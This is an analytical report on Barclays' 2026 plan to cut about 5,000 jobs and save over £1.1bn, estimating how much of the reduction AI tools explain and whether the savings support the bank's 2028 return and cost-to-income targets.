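Job cuts may also contribute more than this, because the 5,000 is a reduction in the size of the workforce and so may be a net figure. If Barclays removes 7,000 posts and hires 2,000 people for new work, its workforce shrinks by 5,000. Gross savings would include the pay of all 7,000, while the pay of the new employees would count as growth or investment. Cutting contractors, whom banks often use for software work, could add to the savings without changing the number of employees.

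In its last big round of cuts, Barclays shed 5,000 jobs in 2023 and made £1.0bn of gross savings in 2024, or £200,000 per job. The similar figure of £220,000 for 2027 therefore suggests that Barclays is again combining job cuts with other savings of about the same size or larger, rather than starting to cut unusually expensive staff.

Some of the other savings come from changes in how customers use the bank. Mawson reported that, according to Cross, better customer technology had reduced call centre volumes by 10% over the past year and call centre staff had become more productive. Employees per branch also fell by around 10%. These changes overlap with the job cuts, since a bank saves little from receiving fewer calls unless it employs fewer people to answer them. They may already have saved money in 2026, in which case only part of the benefit is new in 2027.

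Barclays can save money without cutting jobs by closing premises, switching off old computer systems and paying suppliers less. It should also save on Tesco Bank, because it can stop running two sets of systems for similar products. The February plan put this saving at £0.2bn over three years. Even if Barclays made all of that saving in 2027, and job cuts saved £450m, it would still have to find about £450m elsewhere.

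With 4,000 posts due to go in the second half, spending of £501m on structural cost actions works out at about £125,000 a post. This is an upper limit for average severance, because the spending also covers things such as closing premises. At a staff cost of £105,000 a year per post, Barclays would recover the £125,000 in about 14 months, close to the 15-month payback on the increase in savings.

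### The rand and rupee figures

Some reports outside Britain give the target as 24bn rand or 12,323 crore (123.23bn) rupees a year. If both are conversions of £1.1bn, the exchange rates used were about 21.8 rand and 112 rupees to the pound.

The R24bn figure for the £1.1bn savings target is correct, but rounded from R24.3bn. Mawson converts £1.1bn to R24.3bn, income of £7.4bn to R163.7bn and profit of £2.3bn to R50.9bn, all at about 22.1 rand to the pound. Dividing R24bn by £1.1bn gives a rate of 21.8 only because of the rounding.

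The rupee figure is more doubtful. Business Standard converts Barclays' £2.3bn profit to $3.08bn, or about $1.34 to the pound, so 112 rupees to the pound means about 84 rupees to the dollar. The dollar had already passed 90 rupees in December 2025, so the conversion used an old rate unless the rupee recovered strongly during 2026. At 90 rupees to the dollar, £1.1bn is about 13,300 crore rupees, 8% more than the figure given.

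The figure of 12,323 crore is also much too precise. Barclays said "more than £1.1bn", and an amount that rounds to £1.1bn could be between £1.05bn and £1.15bn, or about 11,800 to 12,900 crore at 112 rupees to the pound.

The words "a year" are more misleading than the exchange rates. Both EconoTimes and Mawson say that Barclays expects the savings in 2027, and neither gives a forecast for each later year. "£1.1bn a year from 2027" is defensible if it means that the cuts made by then will keep costs £1.1bn lower than they would otherwise have been. But it suggests that Barclays will save another £1.1bn in 2028. That would bring the savings over its three-year plan to £2.9bn, which Barclays would be unlikely to describe as "over £2bn".

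## The 5,000 job reductions and how far AI explains them

The 5,000 job cuts are measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Barclays called them "technology-enabled FTE reductions" in its results announcement (IANS, *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era*, 2026). They equal 5.4% of the roughly 93,000 staff at the end of 2025, which the bank rounds to 5%.

The 5,000 job cuts are counted as full-time equivalents, so more than 5,000 people could lose their jobs, because branches and call centres employ many part-timers. If half-time staff held 1,000 of those full-time equivalents, 6,000 people would lose their jobs.

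The number of redundancies could also be well below 5,000, because the reported total doesn't separate dismissals from posts left unfilled after someone resigns. If 8% of staff leave in a normal year, about 7,400 people would have left Barclays in 2026 anyway, and the bank could have cut 5,000 posts without dismissing anyone by replacing only one leaver in three. But many of the cuts must be redundancies, since leaving a vacancy open costs nothing and Barclays is spending about £500m on structural cost actions in the second half of the year.

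Headcount normally excludes contractors, so Barclays could give employees' work to contractors and still report a reduction. The change in headcount in the next annual report may also differ from 5,000 because Best Egg's staff joined the group in May 2026.

Barclays removed about 1,000 of the posts in the first half of 2026, or roughly 40 a week. Removing the other 4,000 by the end of December means about 150 a week. That is a tight timetable because, according to *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, the reductions are still subject to consultation. In Britain, an employer that proposes 100 or more redundancies at one site must begin consulting staff representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. If Barclays had started consulting on 22 October, the first of those dismissals could have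 taken effect on 6 December, and notice periods would have pushed many into 2027.

Barclays probably started earlier. IANS gives its structural cost actions as £201m in the third quarter, up from £93m a year before. Companies generally record severance once they have committed to the cuts and told the staff concerned, which can be months before anyone leaves. (The £93m also replaces the £75m assumed earlier for the third quarter of 2025, and lowers the estimate of adjusted profit growth from 5.7% to 4.9%.)

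### Where the cuts fall

According to Norman, Venkatakrishnan said the cuts fell across the bank, mainly in operational and functional roles that serve its businesses. *Human Resources Director*, citing the BBC, describes a focus on the UK retail bank, with a significant share of the cuts in India, where Barclays does some back-office work for its British operations.

These descriptions are compatible, because an employee in India who checks applications for British current accounts works in a support function and also serves the UK retail bank. Without a split by country, it is impossible to tell how many of the 5,000 posts are in Britain. The split also affects the savings, because a post in India usually costs much less than the £105,000 average assumed earlier.

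Reports agree that support functions account for about 60%, but disagree about what that is a share of. *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, applies the figure to all 5,000 posts.

| What the 60% describes | Source | Posts in support functions |
|---|---|---|
| All the job cuts | 财联社 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Job cuts in the second half of 2026 | Human Resources Director | 2,400 of 4,000 |
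| Cost actions | EconoTimes | Unknown |

On the results call, Cross said that about 60% of the "actions" related to support functions. EconoTimes warns that this is not a share of the workforce reduction. Barclays normally uses "cost actions" for spending, so Cross may have meant that about £300m of the £500m would go on support functions. The number of support jobs cut would then depend on the cost of each departure. Severance probably costs less in India than in London, and closing an office costs money without removing any jobs.

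Human Resources Director takes its version from the results presentation, not Cross's speech, so the same percentage may apply to both spending and posts. The most useful estimate is therefore 2,400 support posts in the second half of the year, but it could be wrong by several hundred.

The other 1,600 or so would come from the businesses themselves. Some are probably in branches and call centres, where Cross reported fewer employees per branch and fewer calls. In February Venkatakrishnan said Barclays wanted to expand its branch network, so the bank seems to be planning more branches with fewer people in each.

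Developers are the only occupation Cross singled out. Barclays had about 19,000 of them in February, roughly a fifth of its staff. Neither Cross's remark nor the 60% figure shows how many developers are leaving. The number could be a few hundred or most of the 2,400, and how much of the announced cuts AI can explain depends heavily on it.

### Unite's response

The trade union Unite opposed the cuts as soon as Barclays announced them. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, accused the bank of using AI as an excuse to get rid of loyal staff. She said employers should improve people's skills so they can keep their jobs as technology changes the workplace. Graham also called the decision short-sighted and rash, and by 23 October Unite was in talks with Barclays that it described as urgent and frank, according to 财联社.

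Graham's two complaints are in tension. If AI is just an excuse, teaching staff to use it won't save their jobs, because the bank will find another reason to cut them. Retraining would help only if the technology is really changing the work. The best way to reconcile the complaints is to assume that the new tools do save time and Barclays has chosen to use that time to employ fewer people. That is a reasonable criticism of the bank's priorities, but it implies that AI contributed to the cuts.

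During consultation, Barclays must discuss ways to avoid or reduce dismissals, but Unite has no veto. The union also has little influence over cuts in India.

Barclays had described AI differently in February, when Venkatakrishnan said that technology was making work more stimulating, according to the transcript of the bank's *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. He praised the "hackathons" at which employees built quick AI solutions to business problems, and said that the winning ideas became real products. He also announced a grant of about £500 in shares for almost every full-time employee below managing director.

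### How the technology programme removes work

Barclays' technology programme starts with its data, and in February the bank said it was moving its core data onto one standard platform. A large bank that has grown through takeovers may hold the same customer's details in several systems, each with its own format. Employees then have to find and correct the differences, and a program written for one system can't easily use records from another. A single platform helps staff as well as AI models, which are not much use when much of a customer's history is missing or in the wrong format.

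The bank is also moving its applications to the cloud. About 89% of them were there by February 2026, up from 75% two years earlier. Venkatakrishnan said this made systems more stable and let the bank release new products faster. The move should also reduce the number of people who look after individual servers.

Barclays is also merging systems that do the same job. Its trading business is reducing its subledgers, the detailed transaction records that feed into the main accounts, from 11 to three. This cuts the number of pairs that could disagree from 55 (11 × 10 ÷ 2) to three. Staff don't compare every pair in practice, so the checking work won't fall by that much, but it should still fall a lot. The bank is similarly moving UK corporate clients from five separate platforms to one.

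Barclays also had more than 250 AI tools and models in use by February. Venkatakrishnan said the systems for wholesale credit risk, which covers lending to companies and institutions, were still too manual. Barclays was rebuilding them and using AI to gather and analyse data and write reports. A chatbot for currency trading produces quotes 75% faster than the old method, and a tool in the American credit card app speeds up responses to customers' questions by 95%.

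Percentages like these are hard to translate into numbers of jobs. If a currency quote takes 15 seconds instead of a minute, the client gets better service, but the trader may have been doing something else during that minute anyway. The 95% figure would matter for staffing only if there were a lot of questions and employees used to answer most of them.

The earlier stages can remove jobs without any AI. Once the bank has merged two subledgers, there is less work for an employee who mainly reconciled them and for the developers who maintained the old one. Barclays describes the job cuts as "technology-enabled", which covers all of this.

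The programme was also unfinished when Barclays announced the cuts. In February Venkatakrishnan said that the cloud and data platforms were in place and that the bank could now use AI at scale, although it was still moving data. In October he said that the bank needed the infrastructure before it could gain from AI, and that AI did not account for all of the job reductions, Human Resources Director reported, citing the BBC. If he is right, most of the benefit of AI is still to come, and perhaps most of the job losses too.

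### The argument that AI caused the cuts

For AI to be the cause of the 5,000 reductions, three things have to be true:

1. AI lets Barclays' staff do the same work in less time.
2. Barclays does not use the time saved to do more work, or to do it better.
3. Barclays would have kept the posts if it had not had AI.

News reports mostly cover the time that AI saves. But a bank under pressure to reduce costs can cut jobs with or without AI, so those time savings don't explain the 5,000 job cuts if Barclays would have made them anyway.

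Barclays' broadest claim about time saved is about Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as email and spreadsheets. About 90% of staff had access to it by February, and Venkatakrishnan said it had saved more than 1 million hours in 2025. A full-time employee works roughly 1,650 hours a year (35 hours a week for 47 weeks), so a million hours equals about 600 full-time jobs, or 12% of the 5,000 reductions.

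Even 600 is an optimistic estimate of how many posts the bank could remove. A million hours a year spread over about 84,000 users is 12 hours each, or 15 minutes a week. A team of 100 would save 25 hours a week, which is less than one full-time post, and that time would be scattered across 100 people. Much of it probably goes on slightly longer breaks or slightly better emails. Venkatakrishnan didn't explain how the bank had measured the hours. Companies often ask users to estimate the time they save, or multiply the number of uses by an assumed saving, and neither method is very reliable.

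The figure could also understate the savings in 2026. If the typical employee received Copilot halfway through 2025, a full year of use at the same rate would save 2 million hours, equivalent to about 1,200 jobs.

Barclays made a larger claim about developers. It said that 19,000 developers could implement code 15% faster after it gave them GitLab, a platform for storing, reviewing, testing and releasing code. Work that took 100 hours would now take about 87, which would free about 2,500 developers if they did nothing but write and release code.

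Developers also attend meetings, work out what a system should do, and fix faults. If coding takes up a third of their time, the same gain frees about 830 posts.

The 15%, the bank's best-known figure for developer productivity, has two further problems. It may measure the time from starting a change to releasing it, and much of that time is waiting. If a change takes 17 days instead of 20 because approval comes sooner, customers benefit but nobody has worked three days less. GitLab also isn't mainly an AI product, though it includes AI features. Moving 19,000 people from a mixture of systems onto a single one would probably speed up their work without any AI, so the 15% may mostly reflect standardisation.

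| Time saved | Equivalent posts | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 1 million hours in 2025 | 600 | 12% |
| Copilot, if 2025 was only half a year of use | 1,200 | 24% |
| 15% faster coding, if coding is a third of developers' work | 830 | 17% |
| 15% faster coding, if coding is all of their work | 2,500 | 50% |

The Copilot and coding rows overlap because developers also use Copilot. Even without the overlap, the two highest figures would add up to 3,700 posts, well short of 5,000.

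All of this evidence dates from February 2026 or earlier, and AI coding tools have improved considerably since then. If all 2,400 support posts going in the second half belonged to developers, the remaining 16,600 developers would each need to produce about 14% more to keep up the same output, which is a modest gain for current tools. AI could therefore explain all of the developer cuts, whatever their number. The full 5,000 cuts are harder to explain, because the remaining employees, including branch staff and bankers, would need to produce 5.7% more on average, and more than that if the bank grows.

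### Fewer developers, twice the investment

Barclays is cutting its number of developers, though it could have used the time they save to write more software. Banks almost always have software to build or repair, and in February Barclays announced that it would more than double its investment over the next three years, with much of it going to technology. If the amount of software work doubled and each developer became 15% more productive, Barclays would need about 74% more developers.

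The sum is crude, because investment also pays for software licences, cloud capacity, marketing and outside suppliers, but the contrast still needs explaining. AI may have raised developers' output by far more than 15% since February. Human Resources Director quotes Cross as saying there would be fewer developers "as AI makes our people more productive", which points to this explanation. Another possibility is that suppliers and contractors are doing more of the new work. A third is that many of the posts involve maintaining old systems that Barclays is switching off, and that those developers lack the skills the new projects need.

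The last explanation seems the most likely for a good part of the cuts, given how many systems the bank is merging. Graham's call for retraining also makes the most sense in this case. A programmer who knows a bank's old accounting system already understands its products and rules, and may learn a new platform faster than a newcomer could learn how the bank works.

There is less evidence that Barclays could use the time saved outside software development. A bank that receives 10% fewer calls has no reason to answer the remaining calls more thoroughly. It could offer faster or friendlier service, but once waiting times are short, most of the time saved will lead to fewer jobs.

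Barclays has said openly that it is using the savings to pay for investment. It is moving money from wages to technology, so in a sense it is using the gain to produce more, but without the employees whose jobs are being cut.

### Would the posts have gone anyway?

Fortune reported that Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023. Microsoft began general sales of Copilot for its office software only in November of that year, so Copilot can have had almost no effect on those cuts. Barclays therefore makes cuts of this size from time to time, with or without the current generation of AI.

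AI may still be important in 2026, even though Barclays also cut 5,000 posts in 2023. The easiest savings come first, so the bank may need better tools to remove another 5,000. Older forms of automation, such as mobile banking, had also been reducing branch work for years before 2023.

The timing of the cuts fits cost pressure better than any particular advance in AI. Investors were unhappy with the bank's costs in the first half of 2026, according to 财联社, and Barclays roughly doubled its planned restructuring spending for the year to about £600m. It brought the cuts forward because profits were strong.

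财联社 reports that on the call Cross linked the second-half restructuring to a simpler organisation as well as to the effects of AI. In many cases the two reasons will be hard to separate. Managers may decide to remove a layer of a department because costs are too high, and find that they can do so because AI now drafts the reports that layer used to write. Neither cost pressure nor AI would then fully explain the job cuts.

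Analysts quoted in the press also disagreed. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell said that banks had not yet moved far towards using AI widely, and would consider security and customer service before relying on it to save money. Will Howlett of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot said that years of heavy spending on technology were starting to reduce workforces. Venkatakrishnan similarly credited years of investment.

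Other banks are planning or considering similar job cuts, but this is only weak evidence that AI is the cause. Standard Chartered plans to remove more than 15% of its corporate function roles, over 7,000 posts, by 2030. HSBC has considered cutting up to 20,000 jobs, though it had made no final decision when the news came out in March. Banks would be likely to make such cuts if AI had made support staff more productive everywhere. They could also make them without AI, because they share many investors, who compare their costs every quarter, and a chief executive finds it easier to announce job cuts after a competitor has done so.

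### The icing and the headlines

Venkatakrishnan summed up AI as "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Many headlines gave it the main role. Business Standard called the cuts an "AI-led cost drive", and Norman's headline described Barclays as "banking on AI savings". Collins (2026), in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs while handing work over to AI*, also put the chief executive's remark in the headline, under a summary that blamed AI for yet more job losses. The summary of Euronews' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it turns to AI* (2026) is more careful and mentions AI "and other technology".

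"AI-led" is the least accurate of these descriptions. Barclays linked AI to job losses most directly in Cross's remark about developers, who are one group within the support functions. Those functions account for about 60% of the cuts.

Venkatakrishnan has reasons to play AI down. He has to negotiate with a union, keep the goodwill of about 88,000 remaining employees, and persuade them to keep using tools they may suspect are replacing them. He also has reason to emphasise AI, since investors want evidence that technology spending pays off. His statement that AI is only the icing is therefore not proof, but it matches the bank's account of its programme, in which data and systems come first.

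Critics use "AI washing" to mean blaming AI for job cuts that have little to do with it. This appeals to employers because it makes them look modern, when admitting that their costs are too high would make them look badly run. Graham accuses Barclays of a form of AI washing.

The charge that Barclays is hiding behind AI is only partly fair as a description of what the bank has said. Its chief executive told reporters that AI was not the main reason for the cuts, which a company trying to hide behind AI would be unlikely to do, and its results document refers to technology in general. The charge is more plausible for the developer cuts, because Cross gave AI as the reason for them when switching off old systems could explain much of the reduction.

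Research on AI washing is of limited use in judging a single bank. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons American employers give for job cuts, and Human Resources Director reports that employers have blamed AI for more than 120,000 announced cuts in 2026, over a fifth of the total. But the count relies on employers' own explanations, which may be false. Total announced cuts fell 39% in the first nine months of the year, to about 573,000. If AI had mainly added to the usual job losses, the total should have risen, so some employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The total may also have fallen just because 2025 was an unusually bad year.

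A survey by Careerminds, another outplacement firm, is more useful because it covers what happened after the cuts. More than half of the 600 human resources professionals surveyed in February 2026 said their organisations had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. If AI had taken over the work, there would have been less need to rehire. The survey relies on people's memories, and respondents may have answered "yes" on the basis of a single rehire, so it does not show that half of all the cuts were mistakes.

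Based on Barclays' own figures, AI appears to account for between a fifth and a third of the 5,000 job cuts, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 posts. The lower figure assumes that the bank can turn some of the hours saved by Copilot and a modest gain in coding productivity into fewer staff. The higher figure allows for better tools since February and some use of AI in call centres. Merged systems, older automation and ordinary cost-cutting would explain the rest. This estimate is rough, and a count of departing developers could change it considerably.

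Barclays could easily publish that count. If the bank has 17,000 developers at the end of 2026 instead of 19,000, has not hired contractors to replace them and is still releasing as much software, Cross's explanation will look sound. If it is advertising for developers again by the summer of 2027, Graham will have the better case.

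## Whether the savings deliver the 2028 targets

Barclays needs the savings to reach the 2028 targets it set in February 2026, but most of the improvement has to come from higher income.

| Measure | 2025 result | Target for 2026 | Target for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoTE | 11.3% | Above 12% | Above 14% |
| Cost-to-income ratio | 61% | High 50s | Low 50s |
| Payments to shareholders | £3.7bn | More than in 2025 | More than £15bn in total over 2026 to 2028 |

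On 22 October the bank confirmed its targets for both years, according to *Barclays Q3 Results Rise, To Buy Back £500 Mln Shares*. However, the forecasts behind them have changed. In February Barclays expected 2026 income of about £31bn, which it raised to about £31.5bn in July. Its only guidance on total costs in February was that its cost-to-income ratio would be in the high 50s in 2026 and that costs would then be broadly stable until 2028. On £31bn of income, a ratio of 57% to 59% means total costs of £17.7bn to £18.3bn. October's forecast of £18.5bn is £0.2bn to £0.8bn higher, so extra costs may have used up all of the extra income.

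### The cost-to-income ratio

The 2026 target looks safe. Total costs of £18.5bn and income of £31.5bn give a cost-to-income ratio of 58.7%, and income could fall £0.7bn short before the ratio reached 60%.

Reaching a cost-to-income ratio in the low 50s by 2028 is harder. Barclays has not defined "low 50s", so the calculations here, which are not the bank's forecasts, use 53%. If total costs stay at the £18.4bn forecast for 2027, income must grow 5% a year from 2026, to £34.7bn, to reach that ratio. The table shows the effect of slower income growth or total costs that are £0.5bn higher.

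| Income growth a year from 2026 | Income in 2028 | Total costs in 2028 | Cost-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £34.7bn | £18.4bn | 53.0% |
| 5% | £34.7bn | £18.9bn | 54.4% |
| 3.4% | £33.7bn | £18.4bn | 54.6% |
| 3% | £33.4bn | £18.4bn | 55.1% |
| 3% | £33.4bn | £18.9bn | 56.6% |

With the higher costs, Barclays would need income growth of 6.4% a year to reach 53%.

The 3.4% row is based on Barclays' income target. In February the bank set a target of more than 5% annual income growth from 2025, when income was £29.1bn. Growth of 5% a year would produce £33.7bn in 2028. Income is on course to rise 8% in 2026, so growth of 3.4% a year after that would be enough to reach that figure. But the cost-to-income ratio would be nearly 55%, which is hard to call "low 50s". To reach 53%, Barclays must either beat its minimum income target by about £1bn or reduce total costs to about £17.9bn.

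Growth of 5% a year is plausible, since income grew 7% a year between 2023 and 2025, with some of that coming from Tesco Bank. But starting from 2026 may understate the growth needed, because the first half was unusually strong. Third-quarter income was £7.37bn, or about £29.5bn at an annual rate, and reaching £34.7bn in 2028 from that level would take growth of about 8.5% a year.

The cost-to-income ratio depends heavily on the savings. Without the 2027 savings, total costs would reach £19.5bn, and the 2028 ratio would be about 56% even with 5% income growth.

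Keeping total costs flat in 2028 will also require savings beyond the £2bn programme. Inflation alone could add about £0.5bn that year, and the programme has only £0.2bn of savings left, so total costs will almost certainly rise if the bank finds no more than that. The rows with £18.9bn of costs are therefore quite realistic.

### Return on tangible equity

Barclays has an estimated tangible equity of about £57bn, which is consistent with figures from ПРАЙМ. Subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month total leaves £4.19bn of shareholders' profit for the first half. Annualising that profit and dividing it by a RoTE of 14.8% gives £56.6bn.

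If extra profit is taxed at 25%, the main rate of UK corporation tax, the effect of the cost plans on RoTE depends on which figure one uses.

| | £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings | £0.1bn fall in total costs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit after tax | £825m | £75m |
| Effect on RoTE | +1.4 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |

The results differ so much because they use different comparisons. The 1.4 points are the difference between 2027 and a hypothetical 2027 in which Barclays made no savings but spent the same on pay rises, technology and everything else. The 0.1 points are the change from 2026 to 2027. The £1.0bn difference between the two cost figures is the rise in other spending, which cancels more than nine-tenths of the savings.

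The 2026 return reflects that year's pay and prices, which will go up, so adding 1.4 points to it overstates how far the savings alone take Barclays from 12% towards 14%. But the 0.1 points are a little unfair to the bank. Part of the £1.0bn covers inflation, which brings no benefit, but part pays for growth and investment, and any benefit from these appears in income, not in costs.

Share buybacks could raise RoTE more than the fall in total costs. If profit stayed the same, an extra £1bn of buybacks would cut tangible equity to £56bn and raise RoTE by about 0.2 percentage points.

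Whether RoTE reaches 14% also depends on how much tangible equity Barclays has by 2028. The bank plans to keep the Investment Bank's risk-weighted assets at about £200bn while reducing their share of the group's total to about half. The group's total would then be about £400bn, 10% more than in mid-2026. If tangible equity also grows by 10%, it will reach about £62bn, and a 14% return will require a profit for shareholders of £8.7bn.

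A rough forecast needs two more assumptions:

- Loan losses are £2.8bn in 2028. In 2025 they were £2.3bn, or 0.52% of lending. The higher figure assumes that lending grows 5% a year and that losses are 0.55% of it, the middle of Barclays' usual range.
- Shareholders keep 70% of pre-tax profit after tax and payments to other investors. They kept 71% in the third quarter of 2026.

With total costs of £18.4bn, income growth of 5% a year gives a RoTE of 15.3% in 2028, and growth of 3% gives 13.8%. If costs are also £0.5bn higher, 3% growth gives 13.2%. The method is probably a little generous, because it gives 12.9% for 2026 if loan losses are £2.5bn, while 杨 reports that analysts expect 12.5%.

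The RoTE target is therefore easier to reach than the cost-to-income target. Growth of 3.4% a year would produce a return of about 14% but a cost-to-income ratio of nearly 55%, so Barclays could plausibly meet the first target in 2028 and miss the second.

### Payments to shareholders

The £15bn payout target depends least on the savings. A 12.5% return in 2026 would mean a profit of about £7.1bn. If profit stayed at that level, Barclays would earn about £21bn over the three years. It would need to keep £5bn to £6bn to support the growth in risk-weighted assets, leaving £15bn to £16bn to pay out.

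Cross told analysts in February that if profits rise as planned, Barclays will have capital left over after the payouts and the doubled investment. It would invest the surplus if it found something good enough, or otherwise give it to shareholders. The payouts still need approval from regulators and the board.

### The structural hedge

Barclays' best argument for its income forecast is that about half of the planned growth comes from the structural hedge, whose income is fairly predictable.

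The hedge steadies Barclays' income from current-account balances, which would otherwise rise and fall with every change in the central bank's overnight rate. It consists of interest rate swaps, contracts in which Barclays pays another bank a floating rate and receives a fixed rate for several years. The hedge also covers some of Barclays' own equity.

In October 2025 Barclays said the hedge covered £233bn and that the bank had lengthened its average duration from 3 to 3.5 years. Seven-year swaps with evenly spaced end dates would have about that average duration. About a seventh of them, or £33bn, would expire each year, close to the £35bn a year the bank expects.

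A £100m swap that pays 1.5% brings in £1.5m a year, and a replacement at 3.5% brings in £3.5m. In February, Barclays gave the average rates on expiring swaps. The figures in the last column are calculated.

| Year | Average rate on expiring swaps | Assumed rate on new swaps | Extra income from replacing £35bn, over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5% | 3.5% | £0.70bn |
| 2027 | 2.1% | 3.5% | £0.49bn |
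| 2028 | 2.7% | 3.5% | £0.28bn |

The swaps expire throughout the year, so about half of each amount arrives in the same year and half in the next. On that basis, hedge income should rise by about £0.6bn in 2027 and £0.4bn in 2028. For 2026, Barclays expects a rise of about £1bn, which includes the delayed effect of swaps it replaced in 2025. The three-year total of about £2.0bn is slightly under half of the £4.6bn income growth needed to meet the minimum target, so the bank's claim is roughly right.

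But half of the hedge's contribution comes in 2026. Barclays must raise income by £3.2bn, from £31.5bn in 2026 to the £34.7bn that a 53% ratio requires, and the hedge supplies only about £1.0bn of that. The other £2.2bn has to come from lending, fees and trading, which are much less certain.

The hedge income is fairly safe. By February Barclays had locked in £17bn for 2026 to 2028, about three-quarters of what these estimates imply for the period. Longer swaps mean fewer expire each year, which slows the growth in income but should keep it going until at least 2029.

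### The rest of the bank's case

Barclays also says its other assumptions are cautious. The plan assumes that investment banking income across the industry does not grow, and that Barclays' own Investment Bank increases income by a low single-digit percentage a year, compared with 9% a year between 2023 and 2025. It requires UK lending to grow by more than 5% a year, about the pace of 2025.

Cutting costs also protects returns when markets are weak, because Barclays starts from a higher return, but it does not make the fall in income any smaller. If the Investment Bank lost a tenth of its income in a bad year, or about £1.3bn, RoTE in 2028 would drop by about 1.5 points on the assumptions above, from 15.3% to 13.8%. If total costs were £1.1bn higher, RoTE would drop by about the same amount, from 14.0% to about 12.6%.

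### What could go wrong

That bad year for the Investment Bank would do as much damage as group income growing by 3% instead of 5%. Trading income can easily move by a tenth, as the weak FICC quarter showed, although a good year in equities may offset a fall. Lending to trading clients and the International Corporate Bank are supposed to be steadier, and they supplied 42% of the division's income in 2025, up from 32% in 2022.

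Barclays wants the Investment Bank to earn a return of more than 13% by 2028. If the division holds half of the group's equity and earns exactly 13%, the rest of the group must earn 15% for the group to reach 14%. On the same rough basis, the rest, including head office, earned about 12% in 2025. The motor finance charge, which should not recur, accounts for up to one point of the gap, but the remaining two points would still require a large improvement.

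Interest rates could raise or lower Barclays' 2028 income. If the bank replaced expiring swaps at the second quarter's market rate of 4.3% throughout 2027 and 2028, its 2028 income would be about £0.4bn higher than at 3.5%. At 2.5%, it would be about £0.5bn lower than at 3.5%, and the swaps expiring in 2028 would pay more than their replacements.

Customers' behaviour may matter as much as the swap rate. If customers moved £10bn from current accounts that pay nothing to savings accounts that pay 3%, Barclays would pay about £0.3bn more in interest a year. Cross said in February that British customers were still moving money into fixed-term accounts.

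Higher hedge income has so far barely widened margins at Barclays UK. Its net interest margin, the gap between what it earns on loans and pays on deposits, was 3.69% in the third quarter, up from 3.68% a year earlier, according to Ingham. This is partly temporary, because some very profitable mortgages from early 2021 have just come up for renewal and Barclays UK is receiving a smaller share of the growth in hedge income in 2026 than it did in 2025. Still, the bank's plan assumes that lending growth will only offset the pressure on margins, so a price war in mortgages or savings would hurt the bank.

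Slower lending would damage the cost-to-income ratio more than RoTE. A bank that makes fewer loans earns less interest, but it also has fewer loan losses and needs less equity, which helps RoTE but not the cost-to-income ratio. Growth at the UK Corporate Bank has already slowed, from 18% in the year to December 2025 to 12% in the year to June 2026.

Tax is another risk to RoTE. Ingham reported on 22 October that John Healey, the chancellor, was likely to raise taxes on banks in his Budget on 28 October. Each extra percentage point of tax on all of Barclays' profit would take about 0.2 points off RoTE in 2028. British banks already pay a surcharge on their UK profits and a levy on their balance sheets. A higher levy would also raise the cost-to-income ratio, because Barclays includes the levy in total costs, but a higher surcharge would not affect it.

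Investment could also overrun. At the February presentation, the analyst Kian Abouhossein said investment was rising from £1.1bn to £2.3bn. He gave no period, but the figures fit Barclays' plan to invest more than twice as much over three years as in the previous three. If £2.3bn is the three-year total, a 20% overrun would add about £0.15bn a year to costs and raise the 2028 ratio to about 53.4%, assuming 5% income growth. The ratio would pass 54% only if the whole overrun fell in 2028.

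Shareholders will find out whether the investment pays off only after 2028, when the hedge is adding less each year and the new fees are supposed to take over. Barclays is directing much more of its investment towards that later fee income, which Cross said lowers returns in the short term. If the projects disappoint, the bank could still meet its 2028 targets, and it could make them easier to reach by cancelling some of the spending.

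## How investors and analysts responded

Before the results, investors wanted both a strong quarter from the Investment Bank and evidence that Barclays was becoming less dependent on it. In *Barclays set for investment bank boost as overhaul in focus*, published on 20 October, Norman (2026) recalled Venkatakrishnan's promise in early 2024 to make the Investment Bank more profitable and a smaller part of the group. Volatile markets had since raised the Investment Bank's share of group income from 44% in 2025 to 48.4% in the first half of 2026, when the division's income rose 11% to £8bn.

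Wall Street's trading gains had also raised hopes. On 16 September Jason Napier, an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, kept his "Buy" recommendation after looking at signals from Barclays' American rivals, according to *UBS stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026), a notice from the German news agency dpa-AFX. The other worry was higher costs, which AJ Bell had blamed in July for holding back the shares even though profit beat forecasts.

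In the third quarter the Investment Bank supplied 42.5% of group income (£3.13bn of £7.37bn), slightly less than the 43.0% of a year earlier. Shareholders wanted the division to shrink, but not through weak bond trading, which accounts for much of the decline.

### Where the shares stood

Barclays' American-listed shares were at $21.74 around 25 October, according to InTickers' *Barclays PLC (BCS) Stock Analysis*, a page on a stock-rating website. Each represents four ordinary shares, so at $1.34 to the pound the price equals about 406p in London. This price is from a few days after the results, so it does not show how far the shares moved on 22 October.

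Barclays' shares fell 3.0% to 414.39p when the bank published its first-quarter results in April, according to Alliance News' *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* (2026). They were worth about the same in late October, although second-quarter profit had risen by more than 30% and the bank had announced another £1.5bn of buybacks.

A price of 406p is also about 4% below Barclays' tangible equity, which was 423p a share at the end of June. As a rough rule, a bank whose profits do not grow is worth its tangible equity when its return on tangible equity (RoTE) equals the return investors require. If investors require 10% a year, the price implies they expect a lasting RoTE of only about 9.6%. Barclays expects more than 12% in 2026 and more than 14% in 2028. Either investors doubt that the bank can sustain those returns, or they require well over 10% a year for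 the risk of owning it.

### Ratings and price targets

UBS and the German private bank Berenberg both left their price targets for Barclays unchanged after the results. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in about a year.

| Date in 2026 | Firm | Rating | Price target | Target compared with 406p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | UBS | Buy | 600p | +48% |
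| 22 October | UBS | Buy | 590p | +45% |
| 23 October | Berenberg | Buy | 620p | +53% |

The last column is a calculation, and uses the late-October price for all three rows.

UBS must have cut its target from 600p to 590p after 16 September but before the results, because the October notice, also called *UBS stuft BARCLAYS auf 'Buy'* (2026), describes 590p as the existing target.

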